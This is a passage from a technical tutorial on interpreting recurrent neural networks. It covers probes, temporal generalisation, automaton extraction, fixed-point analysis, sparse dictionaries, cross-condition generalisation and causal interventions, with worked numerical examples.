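The onion edit worked at every size, including those where the network demonstrably had separate subspaces, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that, because gates in all the networks close in order, a scale that shrinks at different rates for different numbers can imitate sharp closing well enough. The evidence that the small networks use an onion code is that the onion edit succeeded where both linear edits failed. The search procedure did not cause those failures, since in GRUs of 64 numbers that did not receive their own outputs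 as input, the pair swap succeeded 95% of the time and the onion edit only 41%.

A probe can fail to recover information that a network has stored. On the 64-number networks with an onion code, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a general non-linear probe 4%, while a probe that peels off one symbol at a time recovered 97%. When networks of the same size learned the same task without receiving their own outputs, the linear probe recovered 89%. Both kinds of network remembered the sequence almost perfectly, so the linear probe's success depended on whether the network received its own outputs during training.

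The onion account is based on random symbols, and it is incomplete for real words. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM that repeats English words, one speech sound at a time. They subtracted each state from the next to isolate what each sound adds. The additions shrank along the word, as the onion account predicts, but the direction for a given sound also changed with its position, staying similar at neighbouring positions and becoming nearly perpendicular at distant ones. They call this pattern a spiral.

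A turning direction might only reflect the influence of neighbouring sounds, so the comparison used edits made without information about the neighbours. On trials meant to turn a real word into a made-up one, the onion edit succeeded 63% of the time and the spiral edit 72%, with most of the gain from the fourth position onwards. The spiral formula has fewer adjustable numbers, so extra flexibility cannot explain its advantage. Both edits did far better than swapping subspaces, which never exceeded 17% on these trials. The result comes from a single trained network, and adding the same rotation to the original onion formula made it slightly worse, so the spiral may not be the final description either.

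When a linear probe fails, replacing it with a reader of unlimited complexity can produce a match even if the network has not formed the concept. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they took language models with random weights, which could not choose the right name to complete a sentence, and matched them to an algorithm for doing so. Moving a value from one run into another produced exactly the predicted output in 100% of trials, because the matching function had supplied the algorithm.

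Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A narrow hypothesis still offers some protection because it can fail a test. The onion edit, for example, uses one formula for all positions, and it did badly on small networks that store the sequence differently. An all-purpose reader that also succeeds on an untrained network does not offer this protection.

### Codes that change from step to step

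A recurrent network rewrites its state at every step, and it can change how it represents a concept without losing the information. For example, a state of two numbers might rotate by 90 degrees per step. At step 1, a probe reads "singular or plural" perfectly from the first number. The same probe does no better than chance at step 2 and gives the wrong answer every time at step 3, even though the state still contains the information.

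Training a separate probe at each step and testing it at every step shows whether the code for a concept changes over time. The results form a T-by-T grid of accuracies for T steps, known as a temporal generalisation matrix. If the code is stable, accuracy is high across the grid. If it changes, accuracy is high on the diagonal, where the training and test steps match, and lower elsewhere. A low score on the diagonal means even a probe trained for that step cannot read the concept.

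A simpler analysis by Giulianelli and colleagues shows why they needed such a grid to find their LSTM's two codes for grammatical number. They had first trained one probe on all the words together, and it read the number more accurately at the subject and the verb than in between. Its accuracy dropped there because it had to fit two codes at once, not because the LSTM had forgotten the number. The model still went on to favour the correct verb, and in these sentences probes trained for the individual steps generally stayed accurate through the gap.

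The grid also helps explain the sentences the model got wrong. After a misleading noun, the probe's accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the state no longer contained the information. But when there are only two possible answers, a probe that is reliably wrong is still detecting something. The misleading noun has the opposite grammatical number to the subject, so a natural reading is that the noun's number had replaced the subject's.

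A probe can also fail to transfer to other time steps if the whole state drifts, perhaps because it also tracks how many steps have passed. The probe's constant term is then wrong at those steps, even though the concept's direction has not changed. Refitting only the constant at the new step shows whether the failure came from drift or from a change in how the network encodes the concept.

### Turning hidden states into an automaton

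All these tests begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen. With other methods, the researcher starts from the hidden states alone and names the concepts later. The oldest of these methods describes the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1.

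*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on many sequences, record the hidden state after every symbol, and group the recorded states into clusters.
2. For each cluster and each symbol, note which cluster comes next. The result is a transition diagram.
3. Merge any states of the diagram that behave identically.

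The procedure takes a trained network and a sample of sequences and produces a diagram that a person can follow. It relies on what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis, that a network trained on a language an automaton can recognise will group its hidden states to match the smallest automaton that recognises that language.

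*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of this to GRUs and LSTMs that judge whether film reviews are positive. In its worked example, a review shortened to nine words begins "film rival live fine little". When the network's states were grouped into two clusters, the state stayed in one cluster for the first three words, moved to the other at "fine", and remained there until the network judged the review positive. The paper's automata, which attach a probability to each transition, agreed with the network over 90% of the time on average on real texts, compared with less than 60% for an earlier method without probabilities.

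However, Dong and colleagues choose the number of clusters to meet the level of agreement the user requests. A user who asks for 99% agreement will get a bigger automaton than one who asks for 90%, from the same network. The number of states in the automaton is therefore no evidence of how many distinct states the network has. If we ask for ten clusters from a network that counts to twenty, some clusters will have to combine different counts.

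Many automata can recognise the same artificial language, but only one has the fewest possible states, so it can serve as the correct answer to compare a network with. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 such languages at random, trained a network on each, and trained decoders to predict the state of the smallest automaton from the network's hidden state. The decoders were not very accurate, and they did worse on larger automata. Non-linear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the decoders were probably not the cause of the low accuracy.

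The networks seemed not to distinguish some of the automaton's states. Michalenko and colleagues therefore repeatedly merged the two states whose merger most improved the decoder's accuracy. A few merges were usually enough for high accuracy. In one network, two of the six states shared a cluster, and both represented the same pattern, a run of digits between 4 and 6. But merging states always makes decoding easier, and a decoder with only one state to choose from cannot be wrong. Michalenko and colleagues compared their merges with random ones, which improved accuracy less.

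They also checked the transitions. Decoding the network's current state and following the automaton's transition for the next symbol should give the same state as running the network for one step and decoding the result. A clustering can label individual states well and still fail this test, in which case the automaton does not describe how the network moves between states.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a method from research on inferring grammars. The method extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark, and worked better with more data.

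Even an untrained network can yield a plausible automaton. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a tiny recurrent network random weights and ran it on strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar used in psychology. The hidden states formed neat clusters without training. Each input symbol moves all the states into a smaller region, so states that share the latest symbol end up close together, and those that share the last two end up closer still. In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols happen to determine the grammatical state. Earlier researchers had credited such clusters to training, although their own untrained network had also produced them.

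Any clustering therefore needs an untrained copy of the network as a control. A language whose rule depends on distant symbols is also a better test than the Reber grammar, because clusters that reflect only recent symbols will not match that rule.

Even the type of machine needed to describe a system can depend on how the observer divides up its states. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) describes a point circling at constant speed while someone records whether it is to the left or right of a line. The record is a run of "right" followed by a run of "left" of nearly the same length. No finite automaton can describe all the records produced across many possible speeds, because it would have to count runs of any length. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the description needs an even more powerful kind of machine, although the point's motion hasn't changed.

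In the same paper, Kolen started a small network from 1,000 almost identical states, and within 50 steps they had spread over the network's whole range. Two states in one cluster can thus have quite different futures. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, which is a stricter condition than closeness. A researcher can't try every possible input sequence, but can take pairs of states from one cluster, run the network from both with the same inputs, and see whether the outputs agree.

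### Fixed points and the motion around them

Fixed-point analysis avoids drawing boundaries. It treats the hidden state as a point that moves, and looks for places where it would stay put. For a constant input x, a fixed point h* satisfies:

h* = f(h*, x)

A computer finds such points by starting from many recorded states and adjusting each one to reduce the size of f(h, x) − h. Near a fixed point, a small displacement d follows a simple approximate rule:

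f(h* + d, x) ≈ h* + J·d

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much a small change in each number of the old state changes each number of the new one. In certain directions, J only multiplies the displacement by a number λ, its eigenvalue, so after n steps the displacement is λⁿ times its original size. If λ is 0.9, only 12% of a displacement remains after 20 steps; if it is 0.99, 82% remains. If λ is above 1, the state moves away from the fixed point, and if there is a pair of complex values, it rotates. Directions with λ close to 1 are candidates for memory, because the network can hold a quantity there.

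The analysis needs the network's equations and a choice of constant input. It produces a list of fixed points and, for each one, the directions in which the state moves back towards it, moves away, rotates or changes slowly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings from this analysis. For example, networks that classify the direction of moving dots or the sentiment of a text add up evidence along a line of stable states. The arrangement of fixed points is often similar in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs that learn the same task. But the approximation holds only close to a fixed point, and real inputs are rarely constant.

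The study by Torre and colleagues is a good example of what the method can miss. They trained plain recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few unobserved states, jumps between them at random, and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state. The simplest model had two states with a 5% chance of switching at each step, and each state strongly favoured a different symbol. The networks received random numbers as input and were trained to produce sequences with the same statistics as the model's.

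With the noise input switched off, the trained networks settled at a single fixed point from every starting position. One might have expected a stable fixed point for each hidden state, with noise occasionally moving the network between them. With the noise on, the state of the two-state network moved around a closed loop, lingering in two slow regions, one for each favoured symbol, and crossing quickly between them. The researchers wanted to explain this movement, but it disappeared when they turned off the noise.

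To see how the crossings began, Torre and colleagues started many short runs from points around the loop, each with fresh noise. In the slow regions, the most likely output stayed the same for more than eight steps on average, and different noise sent the runs in different directions. They found a "kick zone" next to each slow region, where the output was likely to change within two to eight steps. Beyond the kick zone, the state moved to the other slow region almost regardless of the noise.

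They traced these crossings to six neurons, three for each direction, which they call kick neurons. Two larger groups, about 70 neurons in all, accumulate the noise and push the kick neurons over their threshold. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise that drove them, the network stayed trapped in its current slow region. Doing the same to other neurons did not stop the switching. The weights, the motion and these interventions all support the same mechanism, which is much stronger evidence than a picture of clusters would be.

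The same study shows how an automaton extracted by clustering could mislead. When the hidden Markov model was a chain of three, four or five states, the network matched its statistics without forming additional slow regions. It made finer distinctions through the angle between the loop and the output weights. A researcher who asked for five clusters in the five-state case would get them and could easily match them to the five hidden states, but the network would not have five separate modes. When the model's states formed a ring, or could all switch to one another, the network did form several loops, joined together.

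### Recurring patterns of activity

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) base the method in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* on an idea from the psychology of perception, that people make sense of a stream of sound or images by picking out recurring "chunks". They define a chunk in a network as an average pattern over some of its neurons, plus a maximum distance from that average. Any state within that distance counts as an occurrence of the chunk.

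They find chunks in three ways:

- For small networks, they sort each neuron's activity into a few levels and write the whole state as a string of level numbers. They then join strings that often occur next to each other, much as a text-compression program does. The input is a series of unlabelled states, and the output is a dictionary of recurring sequences.
- When the researcher knows where a concept occurs, such as every appearance of the word "cheese", they average the states at those places and keep the neurons that vary little. The output is a detector for that concept.
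- For large networks without labels, they learn a fixed number of patterns such that each state points in nearly the same direction as one of them. They used 2,000 patterns for each layer of the language model LLaMA-3.

To test whether the patterns affect the network's predictions, Wu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among other letters. They then replaced its hidden state with a stored one. With the stored state for A and input B, the network predicted C. With the state for B and input C, it predicted D, and with the state for C and input D, it predicted E, the background letter. The output shifted as expected every time.

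The hidden state is the network's only memory, so restoring all of it must restore the behaviour that goes with it. The test does show that a stored pattern is close enough to the real states to replace them, but it does not show which part of the pattern carries the letter.

In a second, harder test of the method, the network had already learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN and now had to learn ABCDLMN, which combines parts of two of them. At the D, Wu and colleagues inserted the state that normally follows J and K, so that the network would predict L. It learned the new word more accurately than an identical network without the insertion. The stored state let the network reuse the ending LMN in a new place, which a mere summary of the training data would not have allowed.

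In LLaMA-3, inserting the chunk for "cheese" made the model more likely to write about cheese, and setting the relevant neurons to zero could make it avoid the word. These edits changed only some neurons, so they give more evidence about where the concept lies than replacing a whole state does.

Finding chunks by averaging assumes that a concept has one pattern. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the network uses different patterns in different contexts, the average may blur them, and it could even describe a state that the network never enters. The search without labels assigns each state to its closest pattern, so a state that combines several concepts still counts as one chunk. It also compares only directions, so it treats two states as the same if they differ only in size.

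### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary, by contrast, allows several concepts in one state. It approximates each state as a sum:

h ≈ b + a(1)·d(1) + a(2)·d(2) + … + a(M)·d(M)

The d(i) are directions, called features, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in the state. The strengths a(i) are mostly zero. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns the features and their strengths from a large collection of unlabelled states. It is trained to reconstruct each state as accurately as possible with few active features. A person or another AI system then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

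The dictionary is made of directions, so it will describe any state as a sum of directions, whatever shape the concept has. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from a language model. Words with similar-sounding endings lay along a smooth curve, with perfect rhymes for "-ore" at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along and poor ones such as "wire" at the other end. A sparse autoencoder split this curve into more than 20 features. Together the features described rhyme, but that would be hard to guess from their automatic labels, which included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, legal parties such as "Petitioner", and the boundaries between pieces of web-page code.

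Goodfire also trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and found that the states representing the car's position lay along a curve. Moving the state along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images, or made the car jump to a different place where the line crossed the curve again. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researcher moved the state in the wrong direction.

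An onion code would cause a different problem. Suppose a GRU reads the symbols c, a, c and stores them at scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. A perfect dictionary would have a feature for each symbol, with c at strength 1.16 and a at 0.4. The labels would be correct, since the sequence contains both symbols. But a researcher who recorded only which features were active would get the same result for "a, c, a", and would wrongly conclude that the network had not kept the order.

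## Testing whether the representation is abstract

If every fruit in the data is a banana, a probe that seems to decode ripeness from a network's hidden state may be decoding yellowness instead. A researcher can tell which by training the probe on bananas and testing it on mangoes, some of which are still green when ripe. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) uses bananas and mangoes to explain why abstract representations are useful. If a network represents ripeness in the same form for every fruit, a decoder trained on bananas will also work on mangoes.

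The usual test, which uses new examples of the same kinds the probe was trained on, can't show whether the representation is abstract. Both fruits would appear in the training data, so the probe could learn a mixture of cues that works for each.

### Leaving out whole conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a measure. A condition is one combination of the factors that vary in an experiment, such as "ripe mango". The researcher trains a linear probe for the concept on some conditions, scores it on the others, and repeats this for every choice of held-out conditions. The average score is the concept's cross-condition generalisation.

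Cross-condition generalisation was developed as a measure for recordings from monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response to every image reversed without warning after 50 to 70 trials, so the monkey had to keep track of which of two sets of rules, or contexts, applied. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions. Shortly after an image appeared, a probe trained on all eight conditions could decode the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. Cross-condition generalisation there was at chance, so the neurons carried the context in a form that changed from one condition to another.

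Bernardi and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small, non-recurrent artificial network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as greater than 4 or not. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Probes on the last hidden layer learned all of them almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest, so ordinary probe accuracy would have suggested that the network had 35 concepts. Only the probes for odd versus even and large versus small generalised to held-out digits better than chance.

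With so few conditions, even a random arrangement of states will sometimes generalise by chance. The control baseline came from moving each condition's cloud of states to a random place, keeping its spread, and measuring generalisation again, many times. A concept counts as abstract only if it generalises better than these random arrangements usually do.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. Concept A and an irrelevant factor B each take the values 0 and 1, and the table gives the average state for each combination of A and B in two possible networks.

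| A | B | Tangled network | Additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |
| 1 | 0 | [1, 0, 0.3] | [1, 0, 0.3] |
| 0 | 1 | [1, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 0] |
| 1 | 1 | [0, 1, 0.3] | [1, 1, 0.3] |

In both networks the third number is 0 when A is 0 and 0.3 when A is 1, so a probe trained on all four conditions can read A perfectly.

Now train the probe only where B is 0. A maximum-margin probe puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training states on either side. With two training states, the boundary lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The two networks have identical states where B is 0, so they get the same probe:

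answer "A = 1" if h₁ + 0.3·h₃ > 0.545

Where B is 1, the additive network gives a score of 0 when A is 0 and 1.09 when A is 1, so the probe gets both right. The tangled network gives 1 when A is 0 and 0.09 when A is 1, so the probe gets both wrong. Training the probe where B is 1 and testing it where B is 0 gives the same results. Cross-condition generalisation for A is therefore 100% in the additive network and 0% in the tangled one.

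The probe fails because it relies mainly on the first number, which separates the two training states by 1, while the third number separates them by only 0.3. In the tangled network, the first number is 1 whenever A and B differ, so it matches A where B is 0 and is the opposite of A where B is 1. A direction that works in every condition does exist, but training in one condition doesn't favor it. A low score therefore shows that the common code for the concept, if there is one, is weaker than something else that tracks the concept in the training conditions, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks a common code.

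### The parallelism score

Bernardi and colleagues also compare directions without training a probe. For each value b of the irrelevant factor, take the change in the state when A goes from 0 to 1:

v(b) = h(A=1, B=b) − h(A=0, B=b)

parallelism score = v(0)·v(1) / (|v(0)| |v(1)|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the additive network both changes are [1, 0, 0.3], so the score is 1. In the tangled network they are [1, 0, 0.3] and [−1, 0, 0.3], so the score is −0.91/1.09, or about −0.83.

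With more conditions, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of changes. Bernardi and colleagues don't assume which state with A = 1 should be compared with which state with A = 0, so they try every pairing and report the highest average. In the tangled network, the other pairing also gives −0.83, so the score stays the same.

The score is quick to compute, but it depends only on the directions between average states, not on the distances between them or the noise around them. A network can have a high score and still generalise poorly. In the additive network, for example, adding 0.8 to the first number of both states where B is 1 gives [0.8, 1, 0] and [1.8, 1, 0.3]. The changes from A = 0 to A = 1 are still perfectly parallel. But the probe trained where B is 0 now outputs 0.8 for the state with A = 0 and B = 1, which is over the threshold, so it gets one of the two cases wrong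 and is no better than guessing. This happens because changing B now moves the state partly along A's direction, which raises the probe's output even when A hasn't changed.

### Abstract and disentangled

This last network keeps A in the same form whatever B is, but its directions for A and B are not at right angles. Researchers disagree about what to call such codes. Vafidis and colleagues formally define a representation as abstract if it encodes each factor linearly, in directions roughly at right angles to one another. Their definition of a disentangled representation drops the linearity requirement. When describing their experiments, however, they treat good generalisation as evidence of abstractness and measure angles separately to establish disentanglement. In this experimental usage, which is easier to work with, a concept is abstract if its code keeps its form when other things change,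 and two concepts are disentangled if their codes lie at right angles.

Neither property requires a separate neuron for each concept. Rotating all the states together may spread A over every neuron, but it doesn't change the distances, the angles, or the score of a maximum-margin probe. Individual neurons in the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues responded to several factors at once, so a search for one neuron per factor would have missed the abstract code.

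*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies the stricter property. It calls a code symbolic if each category, such as "red", has its own neuron or group of neurons, which are active only when the category is present. The paper proves that a layer can force a network into such a code if the layer is divided into groups of units and only the most active unit in each group stays on. The proof assumes that the groups match the hidden categories in number and size, and that the network gives exact probabilities on sufficiently many and varied tasks.

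### Many decisions about one hidden point

In their main experiment, Vafidis and colleagues test when a recurrent network develops an abstract code without being instructed to. Each trial has a hidden point x* with D coordinates, each drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. At each of 20 steps, a fixed network with random weights scrambles a new noisy measurement of the point into 40 numbers. The recurrent network receives only these numbers, not the coordinates. At the end of the trial, it must answer N yes-or-no questions at once. When D is 2, each question is which side of a given straight line the point is on. The coordinates could stand for food and water, and the lines for decisions that weigh the two differently.

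The accompanying theorem concerns an ideal network, one that gives the exact probability of "yes" for every question given the measurements so far. It has three main conditions:

- There are at least as many questions as hidden coordinates.
- The boundaries face in enough different directions to cover all the coordinates. A hundred parallel lines would say nothing about position along the lines.
- The measurements contain noise.

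Under these conditions, the network's state must contain the best available estimate of the hidden point. With this type of noise, that estimate is the average of the measurements.

The proof starts from a single boundary. Let k be the distance from the current estimate to the boundary, positive on the "yes" side, σ the size of the noise and t the number of measurements. The correct probability of "yes" is:

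p = Φ(k√t / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because it never stops rising, it can be reversed:

k = (σ / √t) · Φ⁻¹(p)

So the network's confidence determines exactly how far its estimate lies from the boundary, and higher confidence means a greater distance. For example, suppose σ is 0.2 and the network has received four measurements. If it outputs a probability of 0.84 that the first coordinate is above 0, its estimate of that coordinate must be 0.1. If it outputs a probability of 0.5 that the second coordinate is above 0.2, its estimate of that coordinate must be 0.2. Together, the two answers fix the estimated point at (0.1, 0.2). The argument still holds if the measurements are scrambled, as long as different measurements always produce different inputs, because then no information is lost.

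The theorem also implies that a linear probe can recover the estimate. A network usually produces each probability by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. This curve closely resembles Φ, so the weighted sums are roughly proportional to the distances. The coordinates are in turn weighted sums of the distances.

That result applies to an ideal network and leaves two gaps that only experiments can fill. First, it shows that some weighted sum of the state gives the estimate, but a probe may not find that sum. In the tangled network, the third number was such a sum for A, yet the probe trained where B was 0 missed it. Second, the theorem shows that the coordinates lie at right angles when there are many more questions than coordinates and the boundaries are random, but its proof treats the state as the list of scores just before the S-shaped curve, one per question. In the trained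 networks, another set of weights lies between the hidden state and those scores. The estimate can still be read linearly from the hidden state, but the coordinates need not be at right angles there.

### Three quadrants and the fourth

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 neurons. For two hidden coordinates, they divided the square of possible points into four quadrants. They trained a linear regression on three quadrants to predict the coordinates from the final hidden state, then tested it on the fourth. The median r², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression predicts, was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the training data included all four quadrants.

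Both figures are close to the best possible. After 20 measurements with noise of 0.2, the average has an error variance of 0.04/20, or 0.002, and the coordinates have a variance of 1/12, so even a perfect estimator would reach only about 0.976. The shortfall from 1 comes mostly from measurement noise, and the probe lost almost no accuracy in the new quadrant.

As the theorem predicts, generalisation in tests with more hidden coordinates was poor when there were fewer questions than coordinates and improved once there were at least as many. The improvement was abrupt with few coordinates and more gradual with many. Among the recurrent networks, LSTMs generalised best. Small transformers generalised very well as soon as the number of questions matched the number of coordinates, and their codes for the coordinates were already close to right angles to one another at that point. In the simple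 recurrent networks, the angles approached 90 degrees only with many more questions.

Answering the questions simultaneously also mattered. A separate experiment trained a network on two questions: whether the first coordinate was larger than the second, and whether their sum was above zero. The boundaries for these questions face in different directions, so together they would be enough to determine the point's position. But this network received a cue saying which question to answer, and gave only that answer. It used separate regions of its state for the two questions and kept only the difference or the sum, whichever the question needed, so the two coordinates could no longer be recovered. The network did both tasks well, which shows that learning to do enough tasks does not produce an abstract code if the network can discard whatever the current task doesn't need.

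### A sheet of resting states

To see how the successful networks stored their estimates, Vafidis and colleagues switched off the input and searched for the networks' fixed points, or resting states. In a network with two hidden coordinates, the fixed points covered a two-dimensional sheet, forming what is called a continuous attractor. If noise or a stray input pushes the state off the sheet, it returns quickly, but if pushed along the sheet, it stays where it ends up.

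This is a good way to keep a running estimate. Each position on the sheet stands for one pair of coordinates. The state starts near the middle, moves towards the position that stands for the hidden point with each new measurement, and stays where it is between measurements. The network could also keep its estimate through a delay before answering.

A network trained without noise did not form the sheet, and the equations suggest why. Without noise, one measurement reveals the point exactly, so the correct probability is always 0 or 1. A point just beyond a boundary gets the same answer as one far beyond it, so the answers contain no information about distance. The lines divide the square into regions, and the network only has to identify the region containing the point. Averaging measurements doesn't help either, since they are all the same. With noise, the correct answer is less certain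 for a point near a line than for a distant one, so the network has to distinguish the two.

No one could have predicted this failure from the theorem alone, because its guarantee fails only when there is no noise. In the experiments, networks trained with extra noise answered fewer of their training questions correctly, but their codes generalised better when tested at the usual noise level. Choosing between these networks by training accuracy would therefore have meant picking the less abstract code. With enough noise, a network trained on three questions could match one trained on twelve.

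### Abstraction from economy

Factors other than noise can also favour an abstract code. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) studies networks that receive noise-free inputs and are trained with a small penalty on large weights. The basic network has one hidden layer and outputs several yes-or-no labels for each input.

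With two labels there are four classes of input, and a network could give each class its own neuron, with states [1, 0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0, 0] and so on. A linear probe can read both labels from these states, but the parallelism score is 0, because changing a label switches a different pair of neurons each time. Alternatively, the network could have one neuron for each value of each label:

| First label | Second label | Hidden state |
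|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | [1, 0, 1, 0] |
| yes | no | [1, 0, 0, 1] |
| no | yes | [0, 1, 1, 0] |
| no | no | [0, 1, 0, 1] |

Changing the first label from no to yes now adds [1, −1, 0, 0] whatever the second label is, so the parallelism score is 1.

Both codes solve the task, but Wang and colleagues prove that the weight penalty determines which one is optimal. Every solution that minimises the error and the penalty together has a parallelism score of exactly 1, provided that the classes are equally common, the penalty is small and there are at least two neurons per label. The inputs must also either be unrelated to one another or already vary more strongly in ways that match the labels than in other ways.

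The proof covers only the best solutions. Training isn't guaranteed to find one, although ordinary training did in simulations. The proof is also weaker for recurrent networks. The researchers found an abstract code at the last step when the inputs were unrelated, but the mathematics that rules out every alternative in the simple network generally doesn't apply to recurrent ones.

Both theories explain abstract codes for concepts that the training tasks directly depend on. Neither covers the counting network, which receives clean tokens and predicts only the next token.

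### Choosing what to leave out

A cross-condition score depends on which conditions the researcher holds out. Suppose the tangled network's state has a fourth number that holds only C, a second irrelevant factor. If we train the probe for A where C is 0, with both values of B, it has to use the third number, and it is always right when tested where C is 1. If we train it where B is 0, with both values of C, it is always wrong when tested where B is 1. One researcher could therefore report perfect abstraction and another none, from the same network. The average of the two results is 50%, which can't be distinguished from chance. A report is more informative if it gives a separate score for each held-out factor and if those factors are the ones most likely to change the code.

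The held-out conditions may also contain new values or only new combinations of familiar ones. Any three quadrants of the square include the full range of both coordinates, so the fourth contains only new combinations. The r² of 0.96 is therefore little evidence of whether the code would keep its form outside the probe's training range. For the counting network, a researcher could train the probe on sequences of one kind of item and test it on another, or train it on counts up to ten and test it on fifteen. A network could pass the first test and fail the second if its steps along the number scale became smaller as the count rose.

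The held-out conditions are usually new only to the probe. The monkeys, for example, had experienced all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that how well a probe generalises is a good guide to how an animal would handle truly new conditions, as long as those are not too different from familiar ones. One experiment by Vafidis and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because some combinations were new, or nearly new, to the network itself. They trained networks on points whose two coordinates were strongly correlated, so that some combinations almost never occurred, and then tested them on points from the whole square. Generalisation hardly suffered up to a correlation of 0.97 and fell sharply only when the correlation was perfect.

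A network may have an abstract code without using it. Bernardi and colleagues found that cross-condition generalisation for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The accuracy of an ordinary probe also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but this difference was not significant. Those estimates were about three times as uncertain, so the comparison is weak evidence that abstraction mattered more than how easily context could be read out. They also point out that a monkey could adapt to a change of rules by using a large table of remembered trial sequences, without explicitly knowing the context.

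## Testing whether the network uses the concept

We could add one number to the hidden state of a trained counting network to record which kind of item arrived last, with no weights connecting that number to the next state or the output. A probe could read the kind of item from it perfectly, but the network would behave exactly as it did before. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same construction for a language model, where an extra neuron encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights.

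Training rarely leaves a number in the network's state completely disconnected, but it also doesn't push the network to discard harmless information. A GRU may carry traces of old inputs for many steps because they don't affect its errors. A probe can read those traces as easily as information the network uses. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the state and see what the network does next.

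Recurrent networks suit such interventions well. The researcher stops a run at step t, replaces h(t) with an edited state h′, and continues the run from there with the functions f and g. The network has no memory outside the state that could undo the edit, but a second copy of the original information elsewhere in the state still could.

### Removing a direction or adding one

Suppose a probe has found a direction w, of length 1, that carries the concept. The simplest intervention deletes the state's component along it:

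h′ = h − (w·h)w

If deleting a component doesn't change the network's behaviour, the network may not need that component, or it may have a backup. If the behaviour gets worse, the network may have needed the concept, or the deletion may have done unrelated damage.

If the network stores a count as a position along w, deleting the component along w sets the count to whatever position zero represents, which might be no items or seven, rather than erasing it. The network could then give a specific wrong number of responses, and a researcher who recorded only a drop in accuracy would miss that the error was systematic.

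The opposite intervention adds the direction, h′ = h + αw, where α sets how much is added. Bush and colleagues steer their Sokoban network this way. Often w is the average state when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. If the output changes as expected for the concept, adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but the network may produce it in an unusual way.

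*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example small enough to check by hand. A state of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the states [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], which activate the first and second units respectively. Inputs of class B produce [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1], which activate none.

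The difference between the two averages is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding it to the first B state gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], and the answer changes to A. But the only active unit is now the third, which stays at zero for all four natural states, so the edit produces the right answer through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own.

### Exchanging a value between two runs

Instead of choosing how far to push, a researcher can take the concept's value from another run. The run that receives the value is the target, and the run that supplies it is the source. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed, makes the exchange with this formula:

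h′ = Q⁻¹((1 − D)·Q·h_target + D·Q·h_source)

Q is a square matrix that rotates the state into new coordinates without changing any distances or angles. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the new coordinates that are supposed to hold the concept and zeros for the rest. D takes the coordinates marked with ones from the source, 1 − D keeps the others from the target, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back to the original coordinates.

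Take a hidden state of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and suppose that Q gives these coordinates:

count = 0.6·h₁ + 0.8·h₂

other = −0.8·h₁ + 0.6·h₂

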